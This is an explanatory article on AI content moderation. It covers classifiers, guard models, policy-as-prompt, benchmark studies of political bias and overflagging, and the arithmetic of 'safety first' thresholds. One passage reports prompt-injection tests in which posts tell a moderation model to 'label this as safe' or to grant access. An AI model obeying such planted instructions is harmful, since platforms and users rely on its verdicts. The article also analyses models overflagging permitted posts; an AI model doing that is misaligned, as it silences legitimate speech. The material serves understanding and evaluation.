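# AI content moderation and ideologically skewed definitions of harm

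## How automated moderation works and what a skewed definition of harm is

Content moderation means deciding whether user posts break a platform's rules, and removing, hiding, labelling or demoting (showing to fewer people) those that do. Software now finds many of these posts. Automated tools were the first to detect 93.7% of the videos that YouTube removed in early 2023, according to *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), an overview by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator.

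The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms in the European Union took 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms and conditions, rather than to remove content that someone had reported as illegal. Companies therefore have wide freedom to decide what counts as harmful, and people dispute what "harm" means. When a company uses a machine to detect harm, the boundary between harmful and acceptable posts can come from the written policy, the examples that people labelled for training, the leanings a model absorbed from its training text, or the wishes of whoever runs the system. A skewed definition of harm is a boundary, written or learned, that treats comparable posts differently depending on the outlook they express or the group they target.

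### From upload to appeal

Suppose a user writes, "Progressives are poisoning our schools. None of them should be allowed to teach." Over two years, Ofcom worked with six companies, including Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, and pieced together what usually happens after someone posts.

When a user uploads a post, software compares it with databases of known forbidden material and blocks any match. The schools post matches nothing, so it appears within seconds. At about the same time, a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples, scores the post for one or more kinds of harm. Other users may also report it. A very high score can lead to immediate removal. A middling score puts the post in a queue for a human moderator, and it may stay visible while it waits, perhaps demoted. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, orders its queue by how likely a post is to violate the rules, how fast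 it is spreading and how severe the harm could be. Ranking posts by severity already involves the kind of judgment that is in dispute, and the company makes it before a moderator has read the post. The moderator then works from internal guidelines, which contain more definitions, exceptions and examples than the published rules. Companies may keep these guidelines private, so whoever wrote the schools post could read every public rule without finding the one that decided the case.

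How much moderation is fully automated depends on the offence. In late 2022, Pinterest used fully automated tools for 99% of its spam removals and 3% of its self-harm content removals. The human share is shrinking, at least at Meta, where language models have taken over half of all human review requests, according to Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

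If the platform removes the post, its author can usually appeal. The European Commission reported that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed under the EU's Digital Services Act. Users choose which decisions to contest, and presumably contest the ones that look wrong, so this figure is not an error rate for moderation as a whole. Users can also turn to outside dispute bodies, which overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, complained in its *Transparency Report* (2026) of a large number of default decisions, in which the user wins because the platform did not send the content, and nobody determines whether the post broke the rules.

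### The tools

The oldest tools look for exact matches. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, compare them to a word processor's "find and replace". A keyword list misses a banned word if someone changes one letter, and it catches innocent words that contain a rude one, such as "association", the example Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach give in *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020). For images and video, platforms compute a hash, a short string of data that serves as a fingerprint. Better hashes stay similar when somebody crops the picture or adds a watermark. After a gunman broadcast his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, users tried to upload the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times in a day, and hash matching blocked about 1.2 million of those attempts. Matching works well because a person has already judged the file, but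 it doesn't account for why someone posted it. TSPA's *Common Automation Models*, a guide from an association of moderation professionals, points out that a human rights group may post footage as evidence of a war crime and a terrorist group may post the same footage as propaganda.

Developers train a moderation classifier on thousands of posts that annotators have labelled according to a set of guidelines, adjusting the model until its scores reproduce those labels. The classifier then scores new posts. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), a post for the digital-rights group EFF, traces the spread of this method. In 2017 Facebook described its use of AI against extremist content as "fairly recent". A year later Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the ISIS and Al Qaeda material the company removed, AI had flagged 99% before any person saw it. In 2020 the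 pandemic reduced the number of human moderators, and platforms increased their reliance on automation and never reversed it. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that developers never show the classifier the policy, so the model has to infer the rule from the labelled examples. If the annotators leaned one way, the classifier learns to do the same, regardless of the policy text.

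Guard models are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, often using a built-in list of harms. Their makers intend them mainly for screening chatbot conversations. The lists differ a good deal. Meta's Llama Guard 3 has 14 hazard categories and Google's ShieldGemma has four, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), while the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists nine for Alibaba's model. According to a comparison in *TRACE* (2026), NemotronGuard accepts user-defined categories but these three models do not, so anyone who adopts one of the three also adopts its maker's definition of harm.

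The newest approach, policy-as-prompt, gives a large language model the written policy as an instruction. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the method: combine an instruction, a policy P and a piece of content C into one prompt, and have the model return the probability that C violates P. The paper's sample prompt also includes the poster's user name, biography, stated country and follower count, so a verdict on the schools post could depend on who wrote it. The platform can change a rule by editing the text, without new labels or retraining. However, OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat its policy-reading model, and that checking every post against a policy this way takes too much computing to scale easily. Its solution is to have small, fast classifiers select what the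 larger model examines, so the labels used to train those classifiers still determine which posts are read carefully.

### False alarms and misses

A moderation system flags a post when it classifies the post as breaking the policy. A false alarm is a flag on a permitted post, and a miss is a failure to flag a forbidden one. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the policy, and recall is the share of policy-breaking posts that get flagged. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the system flags a post. Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of all posts that break the policy. The invented figures below show one classifier's results on batches of 100,000 posts.

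| Threshold | Prevalence | Correct flags | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 600 | 60 | 400 | 91% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 900 | 900 | 100 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 9,000 | 818 | 1,000 | 92% | 90% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 50% more violations but produces fifteen times as many false alarms. The classifier still wrongly flags fewer than one in a hundred permitted posts, but half its flags are wrong because permitted posts outnumber forbidden ones by 99 to 1. In the bottom row, the same classifier is applied to different users, and its precision rises to 92%. *Automated Content Moderation*, a primer by Chowdhury, a former Facebook risk specialist, treats the choice between taking down innocuous posts and leaving up forbidden ones as unavoidable. The arithmetic supports this for any classifier that makes mistakes.

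Real figures look much like the top row. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Meta could still miss a great many violating posts at that precision. It measures misses by prevalence, which counts views rather than posts (Meta, *Prevalence*), so a forbidden post nobody opens hardly registers. The choice of denominator can also change the impression a figure gives. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that about one removal in ten was a mistake and that fewer than one in a thousand of all posts were wrongly removed, both for the same quarter. With hundreds of billions of posts in that quarter, the second figure could still mean hundreds of millions of mistaken removals.

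Meta's *Precision* explains that the company estimates precision by having people review a sample of removed posts and label them "according to our policies". This measures how closely removals follow the platform's rules, so a platform could enforce a slanted rule with perfect precision.

### Why harm is harder to define than spam

Almost everyone agrees that spam and threats to kill a named person are harmful. People agree less about insult, offence, misinformation and the dignity of groups. Whether a slur insults can depend on who uses it, since members of a group sometimes reclaim the word, and Gorwa and colleagues note that moderators usually lack the context to know whether the speaker belongs to the group. To call a claim misinformation, someone must first settle the facts, sometimes while experts still disagree. The field uses "toxicity" to cover hate speech, profanity, personal attacks,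 defamation and bullying, which are different kinds of behaviour and may not all be wrong.

*Qwen3Guard* shows the disagreement in a comparison of guard models on public test sets. It reports each model's F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. WildGuard scored 89.4 on a test set called Aegis and 72.1 on one from OpenAI, while the smaller ShieldGemma model scored 70.3 and 82.1. *Qwen3Guard* attributes such differences to the test sets' different definitions of unsafe content. The Qwen3Guard models have a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the policy in force. When controversial prompts were counted as unsafe, the largest model scored 91.4 on Aegis and 68.8 on OpenAI's set. When they were counted as safe, it scored 76.0 and 81.3. These tests covered prompt screening for chatbots, not social media, but the measured accuracy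 of any moderation model depends on the definition of harm used to test it.

Philosophers have drawn that line in two main places. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), held that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others. On his account, a newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish a man who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, made the idea more exact in *Harm to Others* (1984), defining a harm as a setback to someone's interests that also wrongs them. He treated offence separately, as a weaker ground for restriction that must be weighed against, among other things, how easily people can avoid it. On this narrow view, a moderator should restrict only direct injury and incitement. The best reason for the view is Mill's argument that people who silence an opinion assume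 they cannot be mistaken about it. Moderators who apply a test of direct injury can largely avoid ruling on the opinion.

The broad view of harm also counts lasting damage to a group's standing. Jeremy Waldron defended it in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). He argued that everyone needs some assurance that the people around them accept them as equals, and that posters or leaflets portraying a group as vermin or criminals wear that assurance away. The best reason for this view is that the damage builds up across many items, so a test that examines one item at a time for direct injury will never find it. Waldron was writing about laws, and mainly about visible and enduring publications, so a platform that uses his argument to delete passing remarks is stretching it.

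Under the narrow view, the schools post stays up because it contains no threat or call to violence. It might come down under the broad view if a political camp is the kind of group whose standing needs protection. That is doubtful, since Waldron's cases were chiefly race, ethnicity and religion. Feinberg and Waldron agree that hurt feelings are not the same as harm, but moderation categories often lose this distinction. For example, Qwen3Guard's "unethical acts" category groups hate speech with stereotypes, "injustice", insults and offensive language.

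Neither a broad nor a narrow definition of harm is skewed in itself, because a broad rule can protect both progressives and conservatives, and a platform can enforce a narrow rule against only one side's threats.

### Four things called bias

Suppose a second post makes the same attack on conservatives instead of progressives: "Conservatives are poisoning our schools. None of them should be allowed to teach." The platform removes this post but leaves up the first, and users complain of bias. The reasoning is the same with the names reversed. Their complaint could mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

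The written rule may be slanted. For example, a policy might forbid calls to bar people from a job for conservative beliefs but not mention progressive beliefs. A moderator who follows it faithfully will treat otherwise identical posts about the two groups differently and make no mistake by the platform's own measures. Few real policies would be this blunt. A slant is more likely to appear in a list of protected groups or in an exception, and anyone with access to the full text can check for it.

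A model can also apply a neutral rule unevenly. For example, a policy might forbid calls to bar people from a job for their political beliefs, whatever those beliefs are, but the model scores an attack on conservatives at 0.9 and the same attack on progressives at 0.4. Only one word differs between the posts, so the gap must come from what the model learned about that word. Swapping the word and comparing the scores reveals this bias.

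Unequal error rates are a separate problem from a skewed definition of harm, and they can arise without anyone favouring an outlook. Suppose the system correctly flags both posts, and users in each camp then quote the attack on their own side to condemn it, which the policy permits. If one camp condemns in plain words and the other uses a style of sarcasm that the training examples hardly covered, the system will wrongly flag more of the sarcastic camp's posts. Someone has to check a sample of each camp's posts against the policy to find this fault. The check won't show the cause, because a slanted reading of the policy would produce the same pattern.

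Outcome disparity, finally, is a difference between groups in how often the platform removes their posts, whatever the reason. If 3,000 users post the attack on conservatives and 1,000 post the attack on progressives, a system that makes no errors will remove three times as many posts from the first group. Removal counts are often the only figures outsiders can gather, but outsiders cannot use them to tell unequal treatment from unequal rule-breaking without fairness tests that compare similar cases. A disparity in outcomes is therefore at most a reason to look for a skewed definition of harm, meaning a slanted rule or a slanted reading.

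Much then depends on which posts are comparable. Attacks on progressives and conservatives are easy to compare, because both groups are large and have power of their own. But the two accounts of harm lead to different conclusions when one post attacks a small, persecuted minority and another attacks the majority around it. On the narrow view, the same words cause the same injury, so a platform that removes only the attack on the minority has a skewed definition. On Waldron's view, the minority's standing is more fragile, so the posts aren't comparable and the platform has understood the harm correctly. Error rates can't decide between these views, because the people who label the test posts must take a side before anyone can count errors.

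## How a model turns a written policy into a verdict

Under policy-as-prompt, the platform controls the text that defines harm but has much less control over how the model interprets words like "hate" and "threat", because the model learned those words before it received the policy.

### From prompt to label

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that anyone can download and run, specifically for this kind of moderation. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the procedure. The developer puts the policy in the system message, the part of a prompt that holds standing instructions. The post goes in the user message, where a chatbot normally receives a question. The model writes out its reasoning and then a label, which can be a bare 0 or 1, the number of the broken rule, or a verdict with a short justification. For the next post, the developer keeps the policy and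 replaces the user message.

Language models learn by predicting the next words in enormous amounts of text, and Palla and colleagues explain that this teaches them to associate words and phrases with their typical contexts. Given a policy and a post, the model continues the text with whatever reasoning and label its training makes likely, rather than looking up rules as a database would. The policy changes what is likely, but the associations learned in training still affect the result.

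The written reasoning can help a platform spot a rule the model misread, but it isn't a reliable record of how the model reached its verdict. OpenAI warns in its *Technical Report* (2025) on the same model that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt. OpenAI also tested the model with several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label matched. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard got 46.3% right, and the best system in the test, an internal OpenAI model, got 52.2%.

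A post can also contain its own instructions, such as "label this as safe." OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to obey the system message when the user message contradicts it. In one test, OpenAI tried the same kind of trick, using user messages to get the model to say "access granted" against its standing instructions. The larger version resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, for which it doesn't recommend the model.

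### What fills the gap in a vague instruction

If the system message contains only "prioritise safety" or "remove harmful content", the model will still label every post. Because neither instruction defines harm, the model uses the definition it learned in training, which nobody on the policy team wrote or can read. If the training text presented one side's rhetoric as more dangerous than the other's, the verdicts may be skewed in the same way.

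In *Bending the Rules*, Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) discuss a prompt from an online tutorial on moderating with language models. It tells the model to look for content "promoting violence, illegal activities, or hate speech" but doesn't define hate speech. They explain the problem using the distinction in legal theory between rules and standards. A rule fixes the outcome in advance, like a speed limit of 50 miles an hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves the important choice to whoever applies it. The tutorial's prompt is a standard, so the model has to decide what counts as hate speech.

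Keydar and colleagues argue that the same thing happens, less visibly, when the policy is detailed. Facebook's hate speech section grew from about 50 words in 2011 to 1,600 at the end of 2024, before Meta cut it to roughly 1,300 in 2025. As it grew, it gained definitions, examples and exceptions, and came to look more like a set of rules. But a language model weighs many features of a post at once, in combinations that nobody wrote down. Keydar and colleagues call these combinations "rules by the millions", and warn that the standards a model learned in training may differ from the platform's written ones. A platform could train the model to follow its rules more literally, but the model might then lose the sensitivity to context that made it worth using.

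Keydar and colleagues base this argument on how the technology works, and they didn't measure how far verdicts drift from a written policy. If they are right, adding detail to a policy should change the verdicts less than its writers expect.

### ModerationBench

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested this on 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public. Their test set, ModerationBench, has four parts of 1,000 posts each: a random sample, posts Bluesky had labelled as harmful, similar posts it had not labelled, and posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. Two of the researchers judged every post against Bluesky's label definitions, and a third settled most of their disagreements. They found violations in 2.7% of the random posts and 34.6% of the similar unlabelled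 posts.

The researchers then gave a range of models four versions of Bluesky's policy. The shortest had only the labels' names and one-sentence descriptions, 242 words in all. It defined "Intolerant", for example, only as containing "discrimination against protected groups". The second added the rationale, which consists of Bluesky's community guidelines and their four principles: "Safety First", "Respect Others", "Be Authentic" and "Follow the Rules". The third added detailed rules instead of the rationale. The fourth combined all three parts and had 177 rules and about 3,000 words.

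Models flagged random posts most often when they had only the label descriptions, and far more often than the human judges did. Detailed rules roughly halved the flagging and improved F1, the combined measure of precision and recall, by up to 25%. Even the shortest version named eleven labels, so it was much more informative than "prioritise safety". A bare safety instruction would probably produce at least as much overflagging, though Majumdar and colleagues didn't test one.

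The content of the added rules may matter as much as their length. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use for "intolerant", "rude" and "threat", the labels most relevant to political speech. For these labels, the researchers added notes based partly on Bluesky's transparency report. The notes mostly exempt content such as harsh political criticism, crude language used as exaggeration, and dark humour. Models given such exceptions ought to flag less. Notes of the same length that listed further offences might have had the opposite effect.

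The table shows results on the random posts, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 1. All the general models had Bluesky's full policy.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
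| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Llama Guard 4, its own list of harms | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Gemini's F1 score is 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system, which combines automated tools and human moderators. Gemini found two thirds of the violations, but almost half the posts it flagged broke no rules. Bluesky's system raised no false alarms but found only about one violation in eight. Whether Gemini is an improvement depends on how a platform weighs missed violations against false alarms. The scores are also based on only about 25 rule-breaking posts, so a handful of different verdicts would change them noticeably.

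Most verdicts stayed the same however long the policy was. For Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, 95% and 96% of the verdicts on random posts didn't change across the four versions. This is compatible with the fall in flagging, because a model that flags eight posts in a hundred under the short policy and four under the long one has halved its flags while changing only four verdicts. Nearly all random posts are plainly harmless under any policy, so the written text matters for a small number of borderline posts. Political arguments are often borderline.

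A platform can also give the model past decisions instead of detailed rules. With ten typical examples for each label, Gemini scored 0.59, almost the same as with the full written policy. When the ten examples for each label were instead the past posts most similar to the one under review, the models' average false-alarm rate rose from 13.6% to 28.7%. Many of the extra false alarms were for rudeness. The similar examples seem to have encouraged the models to match surface features. Examples also carry over any slant in the decisions that produced them, which is harder to see than slant in a written rule.

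### Why models cite different rules

Majumdar and colleagues had the models judge posts that Bluesky had already labelled, and after each verdict asked the model to quote the parts of the policy that supported it. Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the 177 rules, and Qwen 3.5 never cited 47.5%. The citations were concentrated on a few rules under "Safety First" and "Respect Others". Many of the rules concern matters such as copyright and spam, which the nine labels in this set of posts didn't cover, so these figures don't establish that the models ignored half the policy. The models also produced the citations after the verdict, so the citations show how a model justifies a decision, not necessarily what caused it.

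When Gemma and Qwen reached the same verdict, they tended to cite the same rules most often (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 means an identical ordering). When they disagreed, the correlation fell to 0.58. One post they disagreed on read, "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma labelled it a threat, citing the rule against promoting violence, while Qwen labelled it safe, citing the passage allowing provocative political opinion. Another post said of the American government, "Kill it with fire!" This time Gemma treated the words as hyperbole and Qwen as incitement.

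The policy bans incitement and allows vigorous debate, and either rule can apply to an angry political post. Whether the words count as incitement or hyperbole depends largely on the model, and once it has classified them, the matching rule follows almost automatically. Keydar and colleagues quote a similar observation about courts from the legal scholar Kathleen Sullivan, that where the law works by categories, lawyers fight over how to describe the facts.

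People also had difficulty with these cases. When two of the researchers reviewed the disagreements, they agreed on the better decision in only 40% of the cases where one model's label was "rude" and the other's was "safe". Neither model was consistently stricter in the two examples above, and Majumdar and colleagues did not test whether the differences amount to a systematic bias for or against any group. Still, a platform that switched from one model to the other would treat some political posts differently without changing its written policy.

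### Wording and format

Small changes to the text can have a similar effect. Palla and colleagues at Spotify tested GPT-4o-mini on 2,115 playlist requests that users had typed on a music platform. Moderators had labelled each request as harmless or as breaking a particular rule. The researchers rewrote the policy in several styles while trying to preserve its meaning. A version with bullet points and sections gave the highest accuracy and a wordy version the lowest. Switching the file format from plain text to XML, YAML or JSON also changed the results.

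Two of the rewritten prompts, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, were almost equally accurate, at 78.90% and 78.97%, but the model gave different verdicts on some of the same requests. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, meaning that two systems make about the same number of mistakes but on different items. A platform that tracks only average accuracy would not notice when one prompt permits a user's post that the other removes. Larger models were less sensitive to style but still affected by it. For one of them, accuracy on hate speech differed by about five points between two styles with nearly the same overall score.

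Palla and colleagues also gave the model successively fuller versions of each rule. The shortest version of the hate rule covered only inciting violence or hatred towards people because of characteristics such as race or religion. A later version added calls for violence against such groups, and the next extended this to "violence or exclusion". Average accuracy rose as the policies grew, although it changed unevenly across categories. Playlist requests are a mild test of political judgment, but adding the single word "exclusion" to the hate rule can bring a class of political opinion, such as demands for deportation, within the definition of hate.

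### Writing a policy for a model

OpenAI's guide to writing policies for gpt-oss-safeguard is meant to remove this kind of uncertainty. According to the guide, a policy should have an instruction, definitions of the key terms, criteria that separate forbidden from permitted content, and four to six short borderline examples, some forbidden and some permitted. Writers should avoid words like "generally" and "usually", which leave the exceptions to a rule undefined, and should send ambiguous cases to a person. If two rules can conflict, the policy should state which one takes priority.

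OpenAI suggests keeping a policy to 400 to 600 tokens, very roughly 300 to 450 words, although the model can handle about 10,000 tokens. Putting more policies in the same prompt lowers accuracy slightly. Facebook's rules on hate speech alone run to about 1,300 words, so someone would have to shorten them to reach the suggested length, and the choice of which exceptions to drop would change what counts as harm.

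The table below applies this advice to an invented post: "They pour over our border, live off our taxes and wreck our towns. Enough. Send every one of them home." The policies are also invented, and the last column gives a reasoned expectation, not the output of a real model.

| Policy | Text in the system message | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One line | "Prioritise safety. Remove harmful content." | Uncertain. The model's learned idea of harm settles it. |
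| Defined | "Remove attacks on people for their nationality or immigration status. An attack is a threat, a dehumanising comparison or a call for exclusion. Criticism of immigration policy is allowed." | Uncertain. The post is arguably both a call for exclusion and criticism of policy. |
| Fully exemplified | The defined policy, plus: "Demands for deportation count as criticism of policy, even in harsh language. This exception overrides the ban on calls for exclusion. Allowed: 'Deport everyone who came illegally.' Forbidden: 'They are rats. Drive them off your street.'" | The post stays up. |

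The definitions narrow the dispute to whether "send every one of them home" is a call for exclusion or an opinion about policy, but they don't settle it. Meta's actual rules contain the same tension. Keydar and colleagues report that the rules forbid calls for exclusion based on protected characteristics, but since 2025 have also made room for people who "call for exclusion or use insulting language" when discussing immigration.

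Adding detail to a policy makes verdicts more predictable without making them neutral. The policy with full examples settles the question, but the platform could have settled it the other way. If the platform had written that the ban on calls for exclusion overrides the exception, and had listed a demand for deportation among the forbidden examples, the same model should remove the post.

Suppose someone replies, "People who want closed borders wreck our towns. Throw every one of them out of the country." Under the defined policy this reply stays up, because the list of protected characteristics doesn't include political opinion. On a broad view of harm, there may be a good reason to protect immigrants and not their opponents, though a critic may call this distinction slanted. Both sides can read the rule and argue about it, which they can't do if the distinction exists only in the model's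 training.

### Rules with exceptions

The exemplified policy works only if the model applies exceptions correctly. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this skill in *SafePyramid* with 1,000 invented conversations between users and chatbots about topics such as fraud, privacy and discrimination. Each conversation came with three policies. The simplest had about 16 rules that a model could check one by one. The second added exceptions, which can excuse an apparent violation, and conditions, which can turn permitted behaviour into a violation. The third had a similar structure but used entirely fictional concepts, so that a model couldn't rely on what it already knew about safety.

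A model passed a case only if it listed exactly the rules that the conversation broke, usually five to seven of them. GPT-5.5 passed 54.0% of cases with the simple policies, 35.3% with exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% with the fictional concepts. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard passed 38.6%, 2.0% and 0.2%. This test is much harsher than asking whether a post should stay up, because a model can miss one rule of six and still reach the right overall verdict. The conversations differ from social media posts, and language models wrote both the conversations and the policies, though human experts checked samples.

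With simple rules, a common mistake was to react to a keyword without checking who was speaking or whether they agreed with the statement. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement as the chatbot's own view even though the chatbot had attributed it to someone else or denied it. On social media, the equivalent mistake would be to remove a post that quotes a slur in order to condemn it. When a rule had exceptions, models often relied on one phrase that seemed to trigger the exception and overlooked context that ruled it out. In the immigration example, a model might allow a real attack because it mentions "policy" once.

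Zhang and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-safeguard on one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered. Its score on policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. Much of the difficulty therefore came from finding and combining rules in a long text. A platform can reduce that difficulty by splitting the policy into separate questions, though this takes more computing. The same change raised the model's score on the fictional policies only to 8.0%. Those policies were also slightly longer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar definitions. Still, the low scores suggest that models apply a definition much better when it resembles one they were trained on, so a platform with an unusual definition of harm should expect more mistakes.

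### Definitions built into guard models

OpenAI uses the term "prebaked" for guard models that have a fixed list of harms rather than working from the customer's policy. In ModerationBench, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 when it used its own list of harms, against 0.44 for Llama 4 Scout, the general model that Majumdar and colleagues treat as its base. Human judges found no violations of Bluesky's rules in the posts from news outlets, universities and other verified organisations, but Llama Guard flagged 15% of them. It also missed nearly half the violations among the posts that Bluesky had labelled.

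Some of this failure comes from differing definitions of harm. Meta trained Llama Guard to screen chatbot conversations for Meta's list of harms, but the researchers scored it against Bluesky's, which includes rudeness and non-sexual nudity. When they replaced the built-in list with Bluesky's policy, F1 rose only to 0.24, and the model still labelled many insults as safe even though the policy covered them. Training on one definition of harm had apparently made it hard for the model to apply another.

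A model that accepts a customer's policy can still apply it poorly. Shieldstral, a guard model that Mistral designed to work with changing policies, flagged 34% of the random posts and had an F1 of 0.13, compared with 0.35 for a general Mistral model. Shieldstral is about an eighth the size of the general model, which may explain part of the gap.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, examined four guard and moderation systems and four general models using 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs that members of the targeted groups sometimes reclaim. At least five people from the relevant community had judged each post. The built-in definitions varied widely. Llama Guard 3 defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people for their personal characteristics, which should exclude friendly use within a group. ShieldGemma's policy names racial slurs explicitly. WildGuard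 doesn't define its category for toxic language and hate speech, and its output doesn't show which category led to a flag.

No system reliably agreed with the communities' judgments, and all of them did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. Systems built for moderation did about as well as the others. Only systems that take their policy from the prompt could be steered, and adding explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed their justifications more than their decisions.

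This seems at odds with ModerationBench, where more detailed text reduced overflagging. One likely explanation is that a model can recognise exaggeration or political criticism from the words of the post, but reclaimed use depends on who is speaking and to whom, which a better definition doesn't tell the model.

### Governing by prompt

In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue that a prompt cannot govern a model's behaviour even when the policy is well written. They describe a "prompt stack" in which a model ranks the instructions of the company that built it above those of the developers who use it, so a platform's policy is one instruction in a hierarchy that others control. Majumdar and colleagues ran into a version of this when they gave Gemini example posts along with the one under review. Google's own filter blocked the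 prompts for 11.4% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful before the model produced a verdict, compared with 0.7% refused when Gemini received written instructions alone. Platforms that run an open model on their own computers avoid the outside filter, but they still inherit the model's training.

Human moderators discuss difficult cases, notice when a community's language changes and tell the policy's writers what they learn. Neumann and colleagues also object that this exchange weakens if a model takes over, and that communities may start rewriting their rules to suit the model. Palla and colleagues similarly worry that platforms will come to prefer simple rules because models process them well. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist human decisions, since a model can't take responsibility for a removal that a user appeals.

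Their paper is a short position piece without experiments, and its conclusion is stronger than its evidence. Human moderators also misread rules and disagree with each other, and a platform can let users appeal to a person whether a human or a model made the original decision. ModerationBench and SafePyramid give good support to the narrower point that a policy text doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes.

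It also makes a skewed verdict harder to trace. When a model wrongly removes a post, Palla and colleagues note, the fault may lie in the policy's wording, the model's interpretation or the interaction between them. A platform can investigate by testing the post on the same model with a reworded policy, then on a different model with the original policy. Outsiders usually have neither the prompt nor the model, so they can see only the removal.

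## What "put safety first" does to the rate of errors

The instruction "put safety first" means that missing a harmful post is worse than flagging a harmless one. It doesn't change which posts the policy forbids, but a system that follows it should flag some posts it would otherwise have left up. How many more it should flag depends on how much worse a miss is, which the instruction doesn't specify.

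### The cost-based threshold

Let p be the probability that a post breaks the policy. Flagging the post is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Leaving the post up has an expected cost of p × C(miss). Flagging is at least as cheap when

(1 − p) × C(false alarm) ≤ p × C(miss),

which rearranges to

p ≥ C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

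*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule, with an example from banking. A bank may be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost so much.

The threshold, meaning the probability of harm at which the system should flag a post, depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, and the system should flag a post that is 90% likely to be harmless. If no number of false alarms could outweigh one miss, the threshold falls to zero and the system should flag everything. Nobody wants that, so anyone who asks for safety first must be assuming some finite ratio, even if they have never worked it out.

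The ratio also depends on whose losses count. In Elkan's example, refusing a legitimate payment annoys a customer. A platform that likewise counts a false alarm only as an annoyed user will choose a lower threshold than one that also counts the loss to people who would have read the post. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026), which covers filters for harmful messages among other uses, classes a miss as a "critical failure" and a false alarm as a "utility loss", which may understate the harm to the user whose post is removed.

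### A million posts

Majumdar and colleagues found that 2.7% of random Bluesky posts broke the rules. At that rate, a million posts would include 27,000 forbidden posts and 973,000 permitted ones. The table gives invented results for one classifier at two thresholds.

| Setting | Recall | Share of permitted posts flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67% | 1% | 18,090 | 9,730 | 8,910 |
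| Safety first | 90% | 5% | 24,300 | 48,650 | 2,700 |

The safety-first setting catches 6,210 more violations and wrongly flags 38,920 more permitted posts. Precision falls from 65% to 33%. Each additional violation caught comes with about 6.3 additional false alarms, so the change is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 6.3 times as bad as a false alarm, which it is if a miss counts as nine times as bad. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the safety-first setting is worse than no moderation, because it makes 51,350 mistakes, while removing nothing would make 27,000.

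### Who gets the extra false alarms

Lowering the threshold for flagging posts from 0.5 to 0.1 changes the outcome only for posts that score between those numbers. Few gardening posts do, but people who discuss slurs, war, religion or sexuality use many of the same words as people who break the rules, so more of their permitted posts fall in that range. If 10 of every 10,000 permitted gardening posts and 1,000 of every 10,000 permitted posts about a war score between 0.1 and 0.5, the new threshold wrongly flags all of them.

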